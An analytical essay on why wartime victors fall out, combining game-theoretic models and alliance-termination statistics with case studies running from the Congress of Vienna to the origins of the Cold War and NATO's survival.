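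The leader may also refuse a limited check on its power because it expects the check to grow. Egorov and Sonin give the example of a ruler who would gain from sharing some power with the middle class, because the middle class would then invest more. The ruler refuses if he cares enough about the future, since the middle class would use its new power to demand full democracy. A leading ally could have the same worry about granting a veto over one kind of decision, even if the veto would make its partners more willing to contribute.

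### What changes when the allies meet again

In the basic model, the members receive the prize once. In *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?* (2009), Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin consider repeated play, where patience matters because members have future shares to lose.

The trio of 3, 4 and 5 needs little patience to stay together. Suppose there is a new prize every year. The 4 gets a third of it each year if all three stay. If it helps the 5 expel the 3, it gets four ninths this year and nothing in later years, because the 5 then turns on it. It gains a ninth of one prize and loses a third of every later one. Betrayal would benefit the 4 only if it valued next year's prize at less than a quarter of this year's, and discounted later years at the same rate. Most governments are more patient than that, but one facing an election it expects to lose might not be.

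The 2009 paper considers only strategies that do not depend on members' past behavior. This makes the mathematics manageable but leaves out grudges, reputations and rewards for loyalty. Egorov and Sonin explain that many more outcomes are possible once members can respond to the past and care enough about the future. For example, allies could agree to stop cooperating with any member that helped expel another.

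Reputation can also encourage winners to eliminate their rivals. In another of Egorov and Sonin's examples, the winner of each power struggle decides whether to execute the loser, who may return to power if spared. In one equilibrium, every winner spares the loser. In another, a winner who has killed before is more likely to be killed when he loses, because his successor fears what he would do if he came back. Similarly, the first exclusion of a former ally after a victory could make later exclusions more likely.

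Experiments suggest that people do take the past into account. Agranov (2016) studied repeated bargaining in the laboratory and found that the same partners tended to stay together and keep the same shares. The standard theory, which ignores history, predicts less cohesive coalitions, though it can explain the result if players remember who most recently broke ranks. But the player who controlled the agenda also tended to keep that control, so the partners' loyalty to one another did little to spread power among them.

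Reputation and punishment can restrain the leading member only if the others still have something it wants. If it can take all the gains and will never need its partners again, it loses nothing when they refuse to cooperate.

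## How often have victors fallen out since 1815?

In 12 of the 26 war-winning coalitions since 1815 (46 percent), at least two members later went to war with each other, the political scientists Julianne Phillips and Scott Wolford report in *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power*. That share is too high to treat war between former partners as a freak event, but it doesn't mean that any given ally has a 46 percent chance of fighting any other.

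A coalition counts among the 12 if any two of its members fight, and large coalitions contain many pairs. Two allies make one pair, four make six, and ten make 45. Suppose each pair has a 5 percent chance of a later war, independently of the others. A coalition of two then has a 5 percent chance of being counted, a coalition of four has about a 26 percent chance, and a coalition of ten has about a 90 percent chance. So the same total could come from a few pairs that were very likely to fight or from many pairs in large coalitions that were each fairly unlikely to.

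The figure also doesn't show how long after the victory each war began. Britain and Russia helped defeat Napoleon in 1815 and did not fight each other until the Crimean War, in 1854. Bulgaria attacked its Balkan allies in 1913, a month after they all made peace with their common enemy. The shared victory could plausibly have caused the Balkan war, but it is very unlikely to have caused the Crimean War.

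Wartime partners are often neighbours, too, and neighbours fight each other more than distant states do, whether or not they have been allies. We can't blame the victory for a later war without a rough estimate of how often the same states would have fought anyway. Because there are only 26 coalitions, reclassifying two of them would move the share to 38 or 54 percent.

The 46 percent figure also doesn't separate democracies from other states. Established democracies have so rarely fought each other that probably few, if any, of the 12 coalitions broke down into a war between two of these democracies. The figure therefore likely overestimates the risk of war within an all-democratic coalition by a large margin.

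### Why a dangerous enemy helps

Phillips and Wolford explain the wars with a game-theoretic model in which power shifts between the victors while the defeated side may try to overturn the settlement. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the model works.

One of the two states in Powell's model grows strong enough to expect 0.72 of the prize from fighting. If the two are victors who have agreed to share the prize equally, nobody should believe the stronger one's promise to be content with half.

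Now suppose the defeated enemy could take back 0.4 of the prize while the victors fought each other. The fighting would destroy another 0.1, leaving 0.5 for the winner. The stronger partner has a 0.8 chance of winning, so it could expect 0.4 from fighting, less than the 0.5 it already has. It will keep the even split even without a court to enforce it, and its partner can see this and has no reason to attack early. With these numbers, the promise is believable as long as the enemy could take back at least 0.275 of the prize. If the enemy becomes weaker than that, the stronger partner gains by breaking its promise.

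Phillips and Wolford's statistical finding about shifting power and weakened enemies fits this mechanism, but causation could partly run the other way. A state that expects to fight its partner will arm, which shifts power. Victors who distrust one another may deliberately leave the enemy strong. Only a dozen coalitions broke down, so a few unusual cases could also strongly affect a result that depends on two conditions at once.

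### How alliances end without a war

Allies can also part without fighting. In *Premature Alliance Termination*, Leeds and Savun (2006) examined 304 alliances formed between pairs of states from 1816 to 1989 and recorded how each ended.

| How the alliance ended | Number | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| A member broke a major promise or left early | 105 | 8.8 years |
| The members replaced it with different obligations | 75 | 14.3 years |
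| It reached its scheduled end | 47 | 7.9 years |
| A member lost its independence to an outside power | 33 | 11.2 years |
| Still in force in 2001, or continued on the same terms | 44 | – |

About a third of the alliances ended in a breach. These had lasted slightly longer on average than the ones that ran to their scheduled end, so a short duration doesn't indicate a breach. Some of the shortest alliances had served their purpose.

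The closest thing to a victory in these data is a large fall in outside threat. Leeds and Savun measured threat by adding up the power of each ally's neighbours and of the great powers, leaving out its own allies and states with similar foreign policies. If the total had fallen by more than 30 percent since the alliance began, the risk of an early end, by breach or renegotiation, was 62 percent higher. But this result was statistically significant only at some of the thresholds they tried, and they found no clear link between falling threat and breach alone. The abstract of the published article, *Terminating Alliances*, lists changes in power, changes in domestic institutions and new outside alliances as examples of what leads states to break agreements, but does not mention falling threat.

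Shifts in power had a more reliable effect. When either ally's share of world power had risen or fallen by more than 10 percent since the alliance began, the risk of an early end was 88 percent higher. The finding held at thresholds from 5 to 30 percent. Changes in the allies' own strength therefore seem to matter more than the loss of their enemy, for broken treaties as for wars between former partners.

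The risk of a breach was 55 percent lower when both allies were democracies than when neither was, although only 7 percent of the alliances, about 21, joined two democracies. Alliances between a great power and a smaller one were also 59 percent less likely to end in a breach. Leeds and Savun had expected this because the political scientist James Morrow argues that in such alliances the great power provides protection and the smaller state supports it on other matters in return. If he is right, some of these alliances lasted because the weaker ally gave the stronger one what it wanted, so their survival is poor evidence that both allies showed restraint.

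Contrary to expectation, alliances that required close military coordination in peacetime were about twice as likely to end in a breach as those that required none. Leeds and Savun have no clear explanation, but suggest that ambitious plans may collapse in disputes before they take effect, as a planned military merger between Syria and Libya did soon after 1980. They studied only two-state alliances, so the result may not apply to NATO.

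### Davis's objection

Davis looked at much the same history and concluded that falling out is rare. He studied five coalitions of great powers, from the one that defeated Napoleon to the Allies of the Second World War. He checked whether former allies started to balance against one another, and whether they failed to divide the gains because each feared that the others would get more. He found clear balancing only between the United States and the Soviet Union after 1945, and no case where allies failed to divide the gains for that reason.

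He argues that when allies did quarrel, they usually disagreed about what political order should follow the war, and that they could tolerate a good deal of mistrust as long as they shared core values. He also notes that victorious alliances rarely collapse immediately, and that theorists who call the delay a "lag" should explain what causes it. That is a fair criticism of any count that treats a war as the result of a victory decades earlier.

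But his test about the gains builds a cause into the definition. If two victors fought over conquered land, but national feeling or ideology lay behind their claims, he would not count it as a falling-out. That makes it hard to find out how often allies fall out without first settling why they do.

### The victors over Napoleon

Russia, Prussia, Austria and Britain forced Napoleon to abdicate in April 1814. By the end of that year they were close to fighting one another. At the Congress of Vienna, Tsar Alexander wanted most of Poland, and Prussia wanted all of Saxony. On 3 January 1815 Britain and Austria signed a secret treaty with France, the country they had just beaten, and each of the three promised 150,000 troops if war broke out. Prussia then settled for about two fifths of Saxony.

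Davis treats this coalition as a model of durability and does not discuss the secret treaty, although it is a clear case of balancing against former allies over the spoils. The treaty was also an effective check, because two victors used it to stop a third from taking something it wanted. They had help from France, an outside power, as one would expect from the model of Acemoglu and colleagues. But the check relied on a threat of war and on France still being strong enough to be worth recruiting.

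The quarrel did not last. Napoleon returned from Elba in March 1815, found a copy of the treaty in Paris and sent it to the Tsar, who stayed with his allies anyway. That November the four victors signed the Quadruple Alliance and agreed to meet regularly. In 1818 they admitted France. Davis quotes the historian Paul Schroeder, who thinks the victors wanted "a durable alliance of mutual cooperation and restraint" as well as protection against France. This arrangement, the Concert of Europe, held in some form until the Crimean War.

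Jervis's explanation of concerts fits this case well. He argues that great wars leave the victors with unusual bonds and a dread of fighting again. According to Davis, Jervis also argues that balance-of-power politics requires statesmen to see war as a legitimate tool and every other state as a possible ally, and that a great war makes both ideas hard to accept for a time.

The way the victors treated France also supports Phillips and Wolford. According to Davis, the Tsar opposed breaking France up partly because a France that could still be dangerous would keep his allies Prussia and Austria from going their own way in central Europe.

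Regular meetings gave the members less power over one another than the long peace might suggest. At the Congress of Verona in 1822, Britain opposed a French invasion of Spain to restore the Spanish king's powers. France invaded anyway the next year, and Britain stopped taking part in the congresses. The great powers still avoided war among themselves for another three decades.

### Prussia and Austria, 1864 to 1866

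Prussia and Austria attacked Denmark together in early 1864, and by October Denmark had ceded them the duchies of Schleswig, Holstein and Lauenburg. In August 1865 the two victors agreed that Prussia would run Schleswig and Austria would run Holstein. The following April Prussia allied with Italy against Austria, and by June Prussia and Austria were at war. Austria lost within weeks, and Prussia took both Schleswig and Holstein and pushed Austria out of German affairs.

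Davis accepts that cooperation failed but denies that the two fell out over the duchies, which he sees as a stand-in for a deeper dispute about how to unite Germany and who would lead it. He is probably right that the duchies alone were not worth such a war. But the dispute over leadership was about power as much as principle, because the leading state would become far stronger than the other. Prussia's alliance with Italy is also a clear example of balancing against a former ally, whatever the motive.

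In Davis's account, Austria joined the war as Prussia's ally to protect its position in Germany against Prussia itself. The alliance gave Austria a share in the war and the settlement, but no way to check Prussia once Denmark had lost. Denmark was also far too weak to threaten either victor, and this is the situation in which Phillips and Wolford's model predicts trouble.

### The Balkan League, 1912 to 1913

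Davis restricted himself to great powers and said that a larger sample should include small and medium ones. The Balkan League shows why including them matters. Bulgaria, Serbia, Greece and Montenegro formed it in 1912 through a set of treaties, and within months they had driven the Ottoman Empire out of nearly all its remaining land in Europe. They made peace with it on 30 May 1913, and on the night of 29 June Bulgaria attacked Serbia and Greece.

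The Bulgarians and Serbs had tried to prevent this by agreeing in writing before the war how to divide Macedonia, leaving the Russian Tsar to assign a disputed zone. But the great powers then insisted on an independent Albania, which denied Serbia the Adriatic coast it had expected. Serbia demanded more of Macedonia in compensation, and its army already held the land. Bulgaria, which had done much of the heaviest fighting elsewhere, insisted on the original terms. Greece had no agreed border with Bulgaria. On 1 June, Serbia and Greece signed an alliance against Bulgaria.

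This is close to a pure case of the spoils argument, although each government also claimed the people of Macedonia as its own, so the land had political meaning too. In one respect it resembles the Munich experiment, where players who had borne more of the cost of beating the enemy were more likely to choose a fight afterwards.

The outcome also complicates the idea that a dangerous enemy keeps allies at peace. Once Bulgaria's army was busy fighting Serbia and Greece, the Ottomans retook Adrianople and Romania invaded from the north. The Ottomans were still strong enough to profit from the quarrel, but that risk had not deterred Bulgaria from starting it. A defeated enemy can keep the victors together only if their leaders take the threat seriously.

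### Britain, France and the United States after 1918

The three main victors in western Europe, all democracies, behaved very differently. After the First World War, France wanted to detach the Rhineland from Germany. It gave up that demand in 1919 in return for British and American promises to defend it against German attack. The British promise depended on the American one, and the United States Senate never approved the American treaty, so both guarantees lapsed.

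This would not count as a broken alliance in Leeds and Savun's figures, because the treaty with the United States never took effect. Yet the French had good reason to feel abandoned. The institutions that make it hard for a democracy to withdraw its promises can also stop its government from making them.

Britain and France then quarrelled over how much Germany should pay. In January 1923, French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, to force it to pay. Britain disapproved but did not intervene. Davis takes this inaction as evidence that Britain did not fear French domination, though he allows that some British observers did. In June 1923, with the occupation still under way, the British government announced a home air force of 52 squadrons, enough to match the strongest air force within range, which was France's. That counts as a mild falling-out by the definition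 used here. But Britain built the squadrons slowly and later postponed the target, which suggests that its fear of France was limited.

In 1924 the three countries and Germany agreed on the Dawes Plan, which set a new schedule of payments. France had entered the Ruhr without British consent, but its currency was in trouble and it needed American and British loans, which gave its partners leverage that no treaty had given them. In the Locarno agreements of 1925, Germany accepted its border with France. Davis describes a period in which foreign ministers met four times a year and tried not to act alone. The United States lent money but did not join the Locarno guarantees.

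The three democracies drifted apart without ever coming close to fighting one another. By the time Germany became dangerous again, they had no firm joint defence against it.

### How far the answer depends on the definition

Davis also counts the victors of the Crimean War as a coalition that held together. Austria had joined Britain and France in December 1854 in exchange for a guarantee of its possessions in Italy, and Sardinia had sent 15,000 troops. In April 1856 Austria, Britain and France signed another treaty to defend the peace. Three years later France and Sardinia went to war with Austria over those possessions. Davis mentions the war of 1859 only in a note.

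The table adds the Balkan League to his five coalitions and sets his verdicts beside two other ways of judging them.

| Defeated side | Davis's verdict | Did members arm or ally against one another within five years? | A later war between members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napoleon, 1814–15 | Stayed together | Yes, in January 1815 | Britain and Russia, 1854 |
| Russia, 1856 | Stayed together | Yes, France and Sardinia against Austria | The same three states, 1859 |
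| Denmark, 1864 | Cooperation failed, but not over the spoils | Yes, Prussia with Italy | Prussia and Austria, 1866 |
| Ottoman Empire, 1913 | Not studied | Yes, Serbia and Greece against Bulgaria | The same three states, 1913 |
| Germany, 1918 | Stayed together | Mildly, Britain against France | Italy against Britain and France, 1940 |
| Germany and Japan, 1945 | Fell out | Yes, the Cold War blocs | United States and China, 1950 |

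Davis studied five coalitions and finds one clear case of falling out. The count rises to at least four if arming or allying against a partner within five years is enough, and it is two if only a war within five years counts. All five qualify if a war at any time counts, partly because great-power coalitions are large and so contain many pairs of members that might fight.

A war count can also include a coalition for an odd reason. The most famous falling out, between the United States and the Soviet Union, led to no declared war between them. The coalition of 1945 qualifies because China, one of the victors, fought American troops in Korea under a new government. China entered that war in October 1950, so a count limited to the five years after victory would miss it by weeks.

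The answer also depends on which wars are listed. Wolford gives the pact between Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union as an example of states colluding to conquer and partition a neighbour. They divided Poland in September 1939 and went to war with each other in June 1941. This would be one of the quickest fallings out on record, but a list that treats the Second World War as a single war does not count it separately. Many statistics on war begin in 1816, so they would leave out the victors over Napoleon and the long peace that followed.

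The figure of 12 in 26 and the description "rare" therefore conflict much less than they seem to. Former partners have often gone to war eventually, but great powers have less often done so within a few years. Such early wars are still more common than Davis suggests, because he sets aside two that began within three years of the settlement. He is more persuasive on causes. Allies who agreed about the order they wanted usually settled their quarrels, even in 1815, when they had come close to war. But the more clearly one ally stood to dominate the others, the harder it is to separate a political disagreement from a contest for power.

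### Narrowing without war

All of these counts would miss an alliance whose junior members stayed at peace because they had lost the ability to object. Leeds and Savun treat an alliance as continuing if its governments say it does, even when there are apparent violations. They record Germany's annexation of Austria in 1938 as a breach of the alliance between the two, but they would not record a breach if an ally lost its influence while remaining formally independent and in the alliance.

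The German victory over France in 1870–71 is an extreme example. Bavaria, Württemberg and Baden were independent states when they fought beside Prussia. Before the war ended, they agreed to join a new German Empire, with the king of Prussia as emperor and commander of its armies in wartime. These states never fought each other afterwards because they no longer had separate foreign policies to fight over, so the coalition looks like a complete success in a count of later wars between allies.

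The southern states kept some checks. Fourteen votes in the council of German governments could block a change to the constitution, and Bavaria, Württemberg and Saxony together had exactly 14. But Prussia had 17, so it could block a change alone. Working out who could block whom requires reading the voting rules and checking how governments used them.

American alliances have lasted several decades, compared with an average of about eleven years for alliances in general, according to Wolford's essay *American Alliances and the Long Peace*. He credits them with helping to suppress old rivalries, such as the one between France and Germany. The allies handed much of their defence to the United States, and he notes that it gained influence over their foreign policies in return.

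A related model in *Collective Deterrence* (Wolford, Landry and Galambos, 2026) implies that this burden tends to shift towards a strong leader. As a great power expects to gain more from fighting, its coalition deters attacks better, but its partners contribute less. Allies that contribute little have little to withhold, so an arrangement that keeps them safe can also leave them less able to restrain their leader.

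## Why did the Allies of the Second World War split?

The coalition that defeated Germany and Japan is the one clear case of allies falling out that even Davis accepts. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain fought Germany together for more than three years. None of them made a separate peace, and Stalin kept his promise to attack Japan three months after Germany surrendered. Less than four years after Japan surrendered, the United States and Britain founded NATO with ten other states to defend themselves against the Soviet Union.

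### What each ally wanted

In December 1941, with German troops still close to Moscow, Stalin was already discussing the postwar map with the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden. Stalin wanted more territory and a sphere of influence, meaning a region whose governments would defer to Moscow. According to Davis, Roosevelt accepted that the Soviet Union would have some sphere in Eastern Europe. He hoped to fit that sphere into a system in which "four policemen" (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China) would jointly keep the peace. Churchill wanted to restore France as a great power and keep Germany in one piece, so that the Soviet Union would not dominate the continent.

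At Casablanca in January 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill announced that they would accept only unconditional surrender. This helped hold the coalition together, because it ruled out separate bargains with Germany and let the Allies put off arguing about terms. But it also meant fighting until Germany was no longer a power, which greatly raised the Soviet Union's relative strength. If Phillips and Wolford are right that a dangerous enemy keeps victors together, destroying German power also removed one of the Allies' reasons to cooperate.

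Soviet diplomats were planning for the peace too. *The Big Three After World War II* (Pechatnov, 1995) examines secret reports that Ivan Maisky, Andrei Gromyko and Maxim Litvinov wrote between January 1944 and the summer of 1945. All three expected the Soviet Union to keep cooperating with the United States and Britain, and none sketched a plan for doing without that cooperation. Maisky wanted the Soviet Union to be Europe's only great land power and Britain its only great sea power, and he hoped for American loans to rebuild the Soviet Union. Litvinov proposed an "amicable separation of security spheres" with Britain. At its maximum, his Soviet sphere included Finland, Sweden and Turkey, but he put Germany in a neutral zone.

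Pechatnov thinks these reports were probably the most benign advice Stalin received, and he found no evidence that they directly changed policy. Stalin also wanted cooperation, but he put securing his gains first. Litvinov's approach implied telling the West early how limited Soviet aims were, but Stalin preferred to take the strongest position he could and present the West with a fait accompli. When Litvinov suggested that Britain might want guarantees of independence for countries in the Soviet sphere, Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, angrily crossed out the passage.

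### Poland's promised elections

Britain had gone to war over Poland in 1939 and recognised its government in exile in London. When the three leaders met at Yalta, in Crimea, in February 1945, the Red Army held most of Poland and Moscow was backing a provisional government there. Their compromise, set out in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Yalta Conference Agreement, Declaration of a Liberated Europe* (1945), added other Polish leaders to that government and committed it to holding "free and unfettered elections as soon as possible".

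Nobody could enforce the pledge. An American draft would have made the three powers' ambassadors in Warsaw responsible for observing the elections and reporting on them. Molotov asked to drop the sentence, saying it would offend the Poles, according to the American record in *Malta & Crimea Conferences (ARGONAUT)*, an online collection of conference papers. The Americans gave way on 10 February, according to the minutes reposted in *America at war! (1941–)*, and the final text said only that the ambassadors' reports would keep their governments informed. The leaders also approved the Declaration on Liberated Europe, which committed them to consult about a country only if all three thought conditions there required it, so the Soviet Union could block even a consultation.

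Admiral William Leahy, Roosevelt's chief of staff, later recalled warning him that the Soviets could stretch the wording on Poland almost without limit and never technically break it. Roosevelt replied that it was the best he could do. The Red Army was already in Poland, and he wanted Soviet help against Japan. In return for that help, he promised Stalin gains in Manchuria and the northern Pacific.

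Stalin had a strong reason to break his pledge of free elections in Poland. A free vote would probably have produced a government hostile to the Soviet Union, which had divided Poland with Hitler in 1939 and murdered thousands of captured Polish officers in 1940. Polish communists jailed and intimidated their opponents, and they falsified the election when it finally took place in January 1947.

Molotov thought the Western complaints about Poland showed a double standard. In notes on a February 1945 memorandum, which Pechatnov quotes, he wrote that Moscow had not interfered in the governments of Belgium, France or Greece, because those countries lay in the Anglo-American zone.

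The American government was willing to accept considerable Soviet influence. In the autumn of 1945, Davis reports, Secretary of State James Byrnes publicly accepted an "open sphere" in Eastern Europe, in which Moscow could limit its neighbours' foreign and defence policies if it allowed free elections, open trade and Western journalists. Finland had a roughly similar arrangement for decades, but Stalin did not extend it to Poland, Romania or Bulgaria. *Molotov telegram to Stalin* (1945) shows that at the first meeting of the victors' foreign ministers that September, Molotov agreed that failure would be better than significant concessions to Byrnes.

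### A veto over Germany

Four powers, now including France, each ran an occupation zone in Germany. Decisions about the whole country required unanimous agreement in a council of their commanders, so each power had a veto. France was the first to use it against its allies. It feared a reunited Germany, and in the autumn of 1945 it blocked the central German administrations that the other three had approved at Potsdam.

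The rule kept the four powers from governing Germany together, but each could still act alone in its own zone. The dispute over reparations made joint government even harder. The Soviet Union wanted a fixed sum from all of Germany, and at Yalta the Americans had accepted $20 billion, half of it for the Soviet Union, as a basis for discussion. By the Potsdam conference in July 1945, the Americans feared that the Soviets would strip German industry and leave American taxpayers to feed the Germans.

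Byrnes proposed that each power take its reparations from its own zone. Molotov asked whether each would then have a free hand there, independent of the others. Byrnes replied that this was true in substance, according to the American record in *Potsdam Conference (TERMINAL)*. Under the final agreement the western zones still owed the Soviets some industrial equipment, but in May 1946 the American commander halted deliveries from his zone. In January 1947, the United States and Britain merged their zones economically, and they no longer needed Soviet consent for most of what they wanted to do there.

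Austria had the same four occupiers as Germany, but from June 1946 most Austrian laws took effect unless all four objected, so one power could no longer block them alone. Austria stayed a single state, and the occupiers left in 1955. The rule wasn't the only reason, since Austria mattered less to the occupiers than Germany did and had had a national government since 1945. But the rule let Austrians keep governing while the victors quarrelled.

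### From Iran to Berlin

Britain and the Soviet Union had occupied Iran in 1941 and promised to withdraw within six months of the end of the war. Soviet troops stayed past the deadline of 2 March 1946, while Moscow sought an oil concession and protected a separatist government in the north. They left that May, after the United States applied pressure and Iran promised oil, a promise its parliament later rejected. Moscow also demanded land from Turkey and bases on the Turkish Straits, which connect the Black Sea to the Mediterranean. In Greece, communist rebels were fighting a British-backed government and received more help from Yugoslavia than from Stalin.

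Opinion in Washington hardened during 1946. In February the diplomat George Kennan sent his "long telegram" from Moscow. According to the Truman Library, he doubted that the two countries would fight each other directly but saw a threat in Soviet support for communist parties abroad. In July, President Truman asked his special counsel, Clark Clifford, for a report on relations with the Soviet Union. Clifford and his aide George Elsey delivered it on 24 September. According to Nuremberg Media's *Harry Truman Receives Clifford Elsey Report* (2021), they wrote that the Soviet Union regularly violated its agreements, and they called for more nuclear weapons and troops. According to Davis, the administration's conclusion that Moscow had broken its postwar obligations dates from this report.

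In February 1947 Britain told the United States that it could no longer afford to support Greece and Turkey. On 12 March Truman asked Congress for 400 million dollars for the two countries and promised American support to free peoples resisting subjugation, a policy known as the Truman Doctrine. In June his secretary of state, George Marshall, proposed the programme of aid to Europe that became the Marshall Plan. Each side then took steps that it could regard as defensive but the other saw as a threat.

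| Step | What its makers feared | How the other side took it |
|---|---|---|
| Marshall Plan, June 1947 | Poverty would bring communists to power in Western Europe | An attempt to draw Eastern Europe away from Moscow |
| Soviet ban on Eastern European participation, July 1947, and the communist takeover in Prague, February 1948 | Loss of the Soviet sphere | Proof that Stalin would accept no independent neighbours |
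| New currency in western Germany, June 1948 | Economic collapse in their zones | A step towards a hostile West German state |
| Blockade of West Berlin, June 1948 to May 1949 | The creation of that state | An attempt to force the West out of the city |
| North Atlantic Treaty, April 1949 | Soviet pressure on a weak Western Europe | A military bloc against the Soviet Union |

### Power, politics or mistrust?

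The explanation based on power alone is that the war left only two states that could seriously threaten each other. By 1945 Germany and Japan were in ruins and Britain and France were exhausted, which left the United States and the Soviet Union. The French theorist Raymond Aron called them "enemies by position", a phrase Jervis (2001) discusses in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* The shift in power helps explain why they split after the war and not in 1942, when their political systems were just as incompatible but they had Germany to fight.

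Power explains the early steps of the split less well. Davis points out that the United States did not oppose Soviet territorial gains at Yalta and would probably have tolerated Soviet control of the Baltic states and a westward shift of Poland's borders. Jervis adds that neither government at first saw a world dominated by two powers. American policymakers assumed that Western Europe's strength would be crucial, and Stalin expected the capitalist states to quarrel with each other. Jervis thinks hostility partly caused the division into two camps, because each side responded to it by mobilising its resources and gathering allies.

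Davis puts more weight on the clash of political systems. He asks whether there would have been a Cold War if the Soviet Union had been a well-established liberal democracy in 1945. He doubts that such a state would have manipulated elections across Eastern Europe, tried to destabilise Turkey, Greece and Italy, taken East German industry, or built up huge offensive forces against Britain and the United States. He concludes that the balance of power alone can't account for the break.

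His point about elections is the most persuasive, because the fate of Poland did so much to turn Western opinion against the Soviet Union. His point about German industry is weaker, because France, a democracy, also took German coal and equipment and tried to detach German territory.

A realist could reply that a democratic Russia would still have had the largest army in Europe, memories of two German invasions within thirty years, and a desire for a friendly Poland. Pechatnov notes that the aims in the Soviet reports went back to late tsarist diplomacy, so a different government might also have pressed Turkey and Iran. The counterfactual also changes much else, since a Russia that had been democratic for decades might never have made a pact with Hitler, and Poles would then have had less reason to fear it.

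Both arguments can be partly right. Davis is testing whether power alone was enough to cause the break, and it wasn't if a democratic Soviet Union would have avoided one. But hostile political systems were not enough either. Spain was a dictatorship whose ruler, Francisco Franco, had sympathised with Hitler, yet the United States signed an agreement with it for military bases in 1953. Spain could not threaten the United States, and the two countries shared an enemy.

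The third explanation is the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, and their responses then seem to confirm its fears. If this was the main cause, two governments that wanted only safety could have become enemies by misreading each other. Pechatnov provides some support for this. In January 1945, American intelligence analysts judged that Soviet aims were mainly about security, and Soviet diplomats were secretly writing something similar. In July 1946, Truman's commerce secretary still argued for building trust with the Soviet Union over containing it (Wallace, 1946, *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*). Truman dismissed him that September. Even Nikita Khrushchev, by then the Soviet leader, told colleagues in 1957 that short-sighted Soviet policies had driven Turkey and Iran towards the Americans and British.

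The evidence about Stalin points the other way. Pechatnov's *The Allies are Pressing on You to Break Your Will* examines Stalin's correspondence with Molotov and other colleagues from September 1945 onwards. In a passage that Jervis quotes, it sums up Stalin's view of the British and Americans as "hostile, duplicitous, and anti-Soviet at heart". That November, Molotov (1945) told Stalin that publishing Churchill's praise of Russia had been a mistake, because the praise was meant to hide hostile purposes.

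Jervis also argues that Stalin needed foreign enemies to justify repression at home, so even sincere reassurance from Washington might have failed. He concludes that Stalin's outlook and behaviour were enough to explain the start of the Cold War, though perhaps not necessary for it. This conclusion is tentative. In *Psychology and Security*, he says he has given different answers over the years about whether the search for security drove the conflict.

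Mistrust seems to explain the speed and military character of the break after 1947 better than it explains the original quarrel. The governments understood each other fairly well over Poland. The Americans wanted free elections, and Stalin knew that he would probably lose them. The disagreement was dangerous because both countries were powerful, and their political systems made it very hard to settle.

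### Britain chose the stronger side

In the simplest version of balance-of-power theory, Britain, the weakest of the three, should have joined the Soviet Union, the weaker of the other two. The United States had by far the larger economy and was the only country with an atomic bomb. Maisky and Litvinov also expected Britain to move closer to Moscow, but on the Marxist view that competition for markets and colonies would set the two capitalist powers against each other. Pechatnov writes that the new partnership between Britain and the United States in 1945 and 1946 came as a bitter surprise to Soviet diplomats.

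Churchill began trying to balance against the Soviet Union, rather than the United States, as soon as victory was in sight. Realists can explain this if they assume, as Walt does, that states balance against threats rather than raw strength. The Red Army was in the middle of Germany, while most American soldiers were going home. But Stalin's conduct in Poland also strongly influenced how threatening he seemed to the British.

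The rivalry that Maisky and Litvinov had seen was still real. The United States ended wartime aid to Britain abruptly in August 1945. The next year it lent Britain $3.75 billion on the condition that holders of pounds could soon exchange them freely for dollars. Meeting that condition caused a currency crisis in 1947. Congress also cut off most wartime atomic cooperation. Davis counts the empire among the things Britain lost by staying close to Washington. British governments accepted such terms largely because they feared being left alone in Europe with the Soviet Union. The two democracies remained allies, but Britain had little power to refuse American demands because it could not credibly threaten to leave.

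### A veto that outlived the alliance

The three powers had also agreed on a lasting check before they won the war. At Yalta they decided that each permanent member of the new United Nations Security Council (the three powers, China and France) could veto any substantive decision. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) explains that the League of Nations had suffered from gridlock, because every council member could block action, and from the absence of the United States, which never joined. Giving the veto only to the great powers was meant to keep them invested in the new organisation and let them block operations that might involve their own forces. When smaller states objected at the San Francisco conference later in 1945, the American senator Tom Connally told them that defeating the veto would mean tearing up the Charter, and tore up his own copy.

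Unlike the pledge on Polish elections, the veto did not depend on the goodwill of the other allies. Every permanent member must ratify any change to the Charter, so none can lose its veto without agreeing. By April 2026, permanent members had cast 320 vetoes. The Soviet Union and later Russia cast 156 and the United States 94, according to *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026). The United States cast none until 1970, and rarely needed to during the UN's first two decades because most members leaned towards the West.

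Like NATO's consensus rule, the Security Council veto mainly limited what members could do in the organisation's name. The Soviet Union used 51 of its vetoes to keep out applicants for UN membership, and throughout the Cold War the Council imposed sanctions on only two countries, Southern Rhodesia and South Africa. But the veto could not stop members from acting outside the UN, as the United States did with the Marshall Plan and NATO, and the Soviet Union did when it invaded Hungary in 1956.

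The other members could also get round a veto. In June 1950, while the Soviet delegate was boycotting the Council, the rest authorised military help for South Korea. After he returned, the United States and its partners created the "Uniting for Peace" procedure, which lets the General Assembly take up matters when the Council is deadlocked. They used it against Britain and France in 1956, after the two countries vetoed an American resolution on the attack on Egypt. Britain and France withdrew, largely because the United States refused to support the pound while the operation continued, which their veto could not prevent.

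### When the enemy is all they share

Davis quotes the scholar Joseph Frankel, who held that an alliance between dissimilar states lasts only as long as their common enemy does. The wartime allies still kept some bargains after that enemy was gone, mostly those that required them to leave each other alone. In October 1944, Churchill and Stalin agreed on percentages of influence in the Balkans, giving the Soviet Union 90 percent in Romania and Britain 90 percent in Greece. Stalin did not intervene when British troops fought Greek communists that December, and Jervis names Greece as the most obvious opportunity he did not take. Each power also largely left the others to run their own zones in Germany.

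The agreements that failed required an ally to accept outside influence where its own army was in control, or to govern jointly with the others. They included the agreements on Poland's elections, reparations from the whole of Germany and a common German administration. Litvinov and his colleagues had seen that spheres of influence might become hostile blocs unless the great powers kept cooperating across them. That cooperation was hardest to sustain among allies who had agreed only not to interfere in each other's spheres.

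## Why did NATO outlast the Soviet Union, and have its members restrained the United States?

In 1990 the American political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in *Back to the Future* that the Soviet threat held NATO together. Without that threat, he expected the United States to leave Europe. NATO might then fall apart, and war among the Europeans would become more likely. In 1993 Kenneth Waltz wrote that NATO had years left, but not many. NATO has since doubled its membership and now includes the territory of all Moscow's former allies in the Warsaw Pact.

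### The forecasts and the record

| | 1990 | 2000 | 2014 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 16 | 19 | 28 | 32 |
| US troops in Europe | about 300,000 | about 115,000 | about 65,000 | nearly 80,000 |
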